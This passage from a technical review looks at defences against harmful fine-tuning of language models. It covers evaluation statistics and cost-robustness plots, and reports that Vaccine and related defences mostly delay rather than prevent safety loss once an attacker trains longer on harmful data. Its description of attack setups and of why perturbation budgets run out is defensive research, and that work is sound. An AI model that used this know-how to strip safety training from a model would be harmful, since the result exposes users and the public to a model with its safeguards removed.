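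This experiment would take little computation. At the published step times, training all nine models once would take about 8.4 hours on one GPU. With five repetitions and a 4,000-step harmful fine-tuning attack on each model, the total would be about 48 hours, not counting the time to tune ρ and to generate and judge the answers.

### How many test prompts

For a score near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models tested on n separate prompts each is √(0.5/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap d must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

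n = 0.5 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²

The smallest gap that a test can reliably detect is about 8.9 points with 500 prompts and 31 points with 40. In the Accelerated Vaccine experiment, the entire benefit of full Vaccine was 8.8 points, so even a 500-prompt test could barely detect whether the defence worked at all.

Testing both models on the same prompts helps, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and this affects both models alike. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt cancels that shared part, and only the prompts on which the models differ carry information. If the correlation between the two models' results is r, the number of prompts falls by a factor of 1 − r:

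| Gap to detect (points) | Separate prompts | Same prompts, r = 0.5 | Same prompts, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| 2.8 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 109,000 | 54,500 | 21,800 |

The last two gaps are the differences between full Vaccine and the runs at τ = 10,000 and τ = 100. (Miller gives the saving at r = 0.5 as a third in his example, but his formula gives a half.) The correlation will be unknown until someone publishes the models' answers to each prompt. Two models that differ only in their perturbation interval probably agree more often than unrelated models do, which makes pairing especially useful here. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs these paired comparisons.

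Asking for several answers to each prompt also reduces noise, but only the noise from randomness in the answers. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two-thirds in total. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts do not count as 5,000 independent results, and neither do ten paraphrases of each prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

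Anyone who wants to claim that τ = 10 is as good as τ = 1 should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, say 3 points, and make the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit.

### Why more prompts are not enough

A larger test measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the training method's results vary from run to run. If one model happens to be 3 points safer than another, testing both on a million prompts would confirm the difference without showing whether the interval caused it. The ten random seeds in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study don't measure variation between training runs, because they repeat the attack on a fixed model.

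Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is in line with the spread of Vaccine's repeated scores. With S runs per interval and unlimited prompts, the standard error of the difference between two intervals is 2 × √(2/S) points. With a single run per interval, the standard error is 2.8 points and the smallest detectable gap is 7.9 points, however large the test. Detecting a gap of 2.8 points takes about 8 runs per interval, and detecting one of 0.6 points takes about 174.

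With five runs, 5,000 shared prompts and r = 0.5, the limit is about 4.1 points. Doubling the prompts lowers it to 3.8, while doubling the runs lowers it to 3.2. Using the same seeds for every interval may cancel some of the variation, because matching runs then start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. Fitting one trend through all seven intervals also helps, because it uses every run. If the harmful score is linear in the logarithm of τ, the fit reduces the part of the standard error due to training runs by about a fifth compared with using only τ = 1 and τ = 100.

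### Plotting cost against robustness

The results belong on a plot with training cost on the horizontal axis, harmful score on the vertical axis, and one point for each setting's average over training runs. Good settings are near the bottom left. One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The unbeaten settings can be found by going through all the settings in order of increasing cost and keeping each one whose harmful score is lower than all those before it.

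The costs in this example come from the formula 1 + Kc/τ with K = 1 and c = 0.93, but the harmful scores are invented:

| Setting | Cost | Harmful score | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 1.00 | 59.0 | – |
| τ = 100 | 1.01 | 55.0 | – |
| τ = 50 | 1.02 | 55.5 | τ = 100 |
| τ = 20 | 1.05 | 53.0 | – |
| τ = 10 | 1.09 | 51.0 | – |
| τ = 5 | 1.19 | 51.5 | τ = 10 |
| τ = 2 | 1.47 | 50.5 | – |
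| τ = 1 | 1.93 | 50.0 | – |
| Ordinary alignment, longer run | 1.93 | 58.0 | Every interval |

Comparing the drop in harmful score with the added compute helps to choose among the six remaining settings. Going from τ = 20 to τ = 10 lowers the score by 2 points and adds 0.04 ordinary steps of compute per training step. Going from τ = 10 to τ = 1 lowers it by only 1 more point and adds another 0.84 ordinary steps.

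A difference of 1 point is also well within the noise of the experiment described above, so τ = 1 may not belong on the list. Chance can also keep a good setting off the list, as it may have done with τ = 5. One way to check is to resample the training runs and the prompts many times, redraw the plot each time, and count how often each setting remains unbeaten. Error bars on the points give a rougher check.

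Task accuracy and wrongful refusals each need their own axis, which makes it harder for one setting to beat another on every axis. With 20% harmful data, Huang and colleagues' Vaccine model had a lower harmful score and higher accuracy than the ordinary one, but ordinary alignment takes half the training time, so neither is better on every measure. A third method, elastic weight consolidation, which restricts changes to important weights, had the lowest harmful score of the three, at 50.6, with an accuracy of 80.6%. To keep the plot readable, one can set a minimum accuracy and a maximum refusal rate in advance and plot only the settings that meet both. A minimum accuracy of 90% would remove elastic weight consolidation.

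## Whether these defences withstand stronger attacks

Reducing Vaccine's overhead is useful only if Vaccine protects a model well enough to be worth running. Huang and colleagues' tests mostly favoured it, but much less favourable results from other researchers suggest that it gives little lasting protection against an attacker who can train on harmful data without limits.

### Vaccine in other researchers' tests

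In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared Vaccine with ordinary alignment while testing their own defence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with 20% harmful data and calculated the harmful score from 699 malicious prompts.

| Task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| News sorting | 34.6 | 39.7 |
| School mathematics | 23.9 | 23.6 |
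| Open-ended instructions | 39.5 | 55.9 |

On the sentiment task, Vaccine made the model less safe by 7.9 points, or about three standard errors. Huang and colleagues had found a 3.4-point improvement on the same task with the same share of harmful examples. Both experiments fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 20 passes, so a longer attack doesn't explain the reversal. Vaccine fell furthest behind on the open-ended task, which also had the longest fine-tuning, at 100 passes, but that result comes from a single run.

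Vaccine did better with less harmful data. On the mathematics task, it lowered the harmful score from 10.7 to 7.2 when 5% of the data was harmful and from 15.6 to 13.1 at 10%. It made almost no difference at 15% and 20%, and at 25% it was slightly worse than ordinary alignment.

Vaccine's perturbation budget ρ may not have suited this alignment setup, which would make the comparison unfair. The results still weaken the case for Vaccine, because a company can't rely on a defence that sometimes makes the model less safe.

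### Continued training on harmful data

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens when an attacker keeps training. They classified fifteen defences, including Vaccine and T-Vaccine, and tested six of them. Vaccine was among the six, but T-Vaccine was not. The others were:

- Booster;
- VAA, which perturbs the weights and gives extra attention to the alignment examples on which the model does worst;
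- SAM-unlearning, which uses sharpness-aware minimisation to remove harmful behaviour;
- CTRAP and SDD, which aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

Zloczower and colleagues applied each defence to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and attacked every model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They attacked the undefended models the same way. Each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. They saved 21 checkpoints per run and used the StrongREJECT judge to score answers to 1,000 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1.

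In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average (range 0.022 to 0.520). These rises alone don't show that the defences failed, because a defended model could still end up much safer than an undefended one. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, however, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 0.02, so the test detected no remaining protection.

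Results varied more for other models and defences. The table shows some of these results at the highest learning rate. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | General ability at release | General ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
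| Qwen3-8B, VAA | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | – | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack made the Vaccine model both more harmful and more capable than it was when released. VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception to the defences' general weakening under attack, since its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, VAA had already lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. On Qwen3, VAA's final ability score of 0.255 is about what guessing would give, so its relatively low harmfulness may be partly because the model can no longer answer well.

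Although the study emphasizes longer training, its attack takes fewer steps than the 4,000 in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. It is stronger mainly because all of its data is harmful. Counting repeats, it trains the model on 27,000 harmful examples, compared with 2,000 in a run with 10% harmful data in Huang and colleagues' setup. Comparing the study with Vaccine's original tests therefore can't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of harmful data, though each curve shows how harmfulness changes as the same attack continues.

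Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defences delay harmful behaviour rather than prevent it. The delay is often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. They ran each attack with only one random seed, so small differences between defences are unreliable, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs.

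Results on other models are similar. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that two 2,000-step attacks succeeded against Vaccine about 78% and 80% of the time.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested T-Vaccine in *TamperBench*. For each model and type of attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by no more than 10%. On the Llama-3-8B models, T-Vaccine cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.4 to about 0.08 before any attack, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. They used the defence's default settings, which may not suit Llama 3, and note that its designers had measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a task. The results are therefore poor evidence about T-Vaccine's best possible performance, but they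 don't support using it without retuning.

### Why the protection runs out

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defences fail because each trains against a limited model of the attacker. They express Vaccine, T-Vaccine and several others in one form, which in the notation used here is

min over w of [ max over δ in Δ of L_align(w + δ) + λ L_c(w) ]

L_align is the loss on the alignment data and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. Δ is the set of shifts, to the embeddings or the weights, that the defence trains the model to withstand. For Vaccine, these are embedding shifts no longer than ρ. The objective does not cover larger shifts, which continued fine-tuning can eventually produce.

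Suppose every harmful training step moves the embeddings another 0.001 in the same direction. A budget of ρ = 2 then covers 2,000 steps. Doubling the budget to 4 covers 4,000 steps, but an attacker can then double the length of the attack. Huang and colleagues found that training under larger shifts lowers accuracy, so the defender can't keep raising the budget.

Booster has a similar limit because it prepares the model for a single simulated harmful step. CTRAP also simulates one step. SDD trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, but later training can undo this.

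This account fits the results, but Zloczower and colleagues did not measure how far the embeddings moved or whether harmfulness began to rise when the shift exceeded Vaccine's budget. A real model is also unlikely to have a sharp boundary at ρ, so it may resist some shifts outside the budget and fail under some inside it.

### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

A defence that only delays failure can still be useful if someone can stop the training before the defence fails. When a company fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers, it controls the number of steps, the learning rate and which examples it accepts. It can also test the finished model before returning it. Zloczower and colleagues' attack used only harmful examples, which a data filter would be more likely to catch than a small share of harmful examples hidden in ordinary data.

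Some evidence supports this reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's harmful score rose as they increased the number of passes from 10 to 100 and as they increased the learning rate, so limits on both should help. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07.

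Limiting fine-tuning steps also makes the service less useful. With batches of five, 64 steps cover only 320 examples, while the customer jobs in Vaccine's experiments took 4,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger fine-tuning datasets with a fixed harmful share improved task accuracy but made the model less safe. A company may have to choose between protecting its model and letting customers train it properly. The limit also has to apply to the total number of steps across successive jobs on the same model.

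Controlling fine-tuning also lets the company use a second defence, Antibody, developed by Nguyen and colleagues. It compares the probability the model assigns to each training answer with the probability it assigns to a standard refusal. An aligned model usually assigns the refusal a relatively higher probability when the request is harmful, so Antibody gives that example less weight. If an ordinary example scores 3 log units higher than a harmful one and the weighting uses a temperature of 1, the ordinary example counts about 20 times as much.

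Nguyen and colleagues added the parts of this defence one at a time on the mathematics task. Ordinary alignment gave a harmful score of 23.9. Making the loss on harmful examples flatter during alignment reduced it to 13.0, and weighting the fine-tuning examples reduced it to 4.4. Adding an alignment term that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update reduced it to 1.2. A large part of the improvement therefore came from controlling fine-tuning, but the weighting adds computation to every customer's job because it requires evaluating the refusal for each example.

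None of these controls applies once a developer publishes a model's weights. The defender must finish before release, while the attacker sees the released model and then decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier advice from adversarial attack research that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A test that stops after a fixed number of steps therefore provides little evidence about released weights unless longer attacks give the same result.

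Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) conclude in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to resist fine-tuning can still fail against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning, and that evaluations should cover both kinds of attack.

The evidence gives little reason to run Vaccine at any interval for models with openly released weights. It could still be one layer of protection on a hosted service, provided the company checks that it works better than ordinary alignment on the company's own model and data.

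### Using more computation for a stronger defence

Some researchers have responded to the weakness of existing defences by using more computation. PATCHER, which trains against long simulated attacks on the weights, is one example. VaccineBooster is another, and it builds directly on Vaccine. Akram and colleagues combine the two perturbations in every training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g_h on a batch of harmful answers.
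2. Move the weights a distance ε in the direction that makes those answers more likely, and compute the gradient again, giving g̃_h.
3. Restore the original weights and run Vaccine's two forward-backward pairs on a batch of safe answers. The second pair gives the safety gradient g_s.
4. Update the weights with g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h).

The difference g_h − g̃_h is approximately the gradient of the progress made by one harmful step. Training against it moves the model towards weights where such a step makes less progress. The g_s term preserves safe answers when the embeddings are shifted.

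Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with each method, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples and tested it on ten prompts. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content filter and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

| Defence | Forward-backward pairs per step | Moderation score | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 2 | 0.411 | 3 |
| Booster alone | 3 | 0.401 | 5 |
| VaccineBooster | 4 | 0.315 | 2 |
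| VaccineBooster, repeated run | 4 | 0.329 | 4 |

VaccineBooster takes about twice the computation of Vaccine and four times that of ordinary alignment. Its moderation score is lower than Vaccine's by 0.096, or by 0.082 in the repeated run, but the number of refusals does not clearly improve. Ten prompts are too few to establish either result. If moderation scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.095, which is about as large as the improvement. The test also did not include a model with ordinary alignment for comparison.

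Raising the embedding budget ρ from 2 to 4 lowered VaccineBooster's moderation score further, from 0.329 to 0.221, without additional passes. This suggests that a larger perturbation might improve the score with less computation. However, the result comes from one run on the same ten prompts, and Akram and colleagues did not measure performance on ordinary tasks.

The attack was also short, with one pass over 500 examples, while Zloczower and colleagues' runs presented 27,000. Both Vaccine and Booster lost protection in those longer runs, and combining them doesn't remove the limits on the shifts they prepare for. VaccineBooster therefore shows that researchers are willing to use more computation for safety, but it doesn't yet show that the extra computation makes the protection last.

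Running the full VaccineBooster step only at every tenth training step, with ordinary training in between, would reduce the average from 4 forward-backward pairs per step to 1 + 3/10 = 1.3. Tuning would take some work, however, because the method has three perturbation settings, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* warns that a poorly chosen simulated step size in Booster can make training unstable.

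### Choosing an interval against a weak attack

Settings that work against a weak attack can fail against a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against their weakened attack, then ran the full-strength attack on the same models. Harmfulness reached at least 0.82 in every case, including for the Qwen3-8B model that had scored 0.07 under the weakened attack. They did not tune the perturbation interval τ, but tuning it against a weak attack could cause the same problem.

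Suppose searching for a perturbation at every training step keeps a model safe until its embeddings shift by 2.0, while searching at every hundredth step keeps it safe only up to 1.0. An attack that shifts the embeddings by 0.8 breaks neither model, so they look equally safe, but an attack that shifts them by 1.5 breaks the model trained with the longer interval. A developer who tested only the weaker attack would reasonably choose the longer interval, without learning that it halves the shift the model can withstand.

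A very strong attack can also hide the difference between the two models. If it shifts the embeddings by 3.0, both models fail, just as all six defences ended at nearly the same harmfulness on Llama-3.1. A developer who saw only that result might choose the longer interval, even though the shorter one would have helped against the moderate attack. The developer therefore needs to compare intervals over a range of attack strengths.

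A search of arXiv found no published study that tests periodic embedding perturbation under a stronger attack than the one Huang and colleagues used. Zloczower and colleagues did not vary Vaccine's interval. PATCHER's test of different reuse periods comes closest, but it involved weight perturbations and only one attack.

Measuring how many fine-tuning steps it takes to make each interval's model harmful would fill much of this gap. A hosted service that allows 1,000 steps could then choose the longest interval whose model stays acceptably safe for all 1,000, with some margin for variation between runs. Separate attacks of different lengths, each with its own learning-rate schedule, would give a fairer test than checkpoints from one long attack, whose early steps may fall in the learning-rate warm-up.
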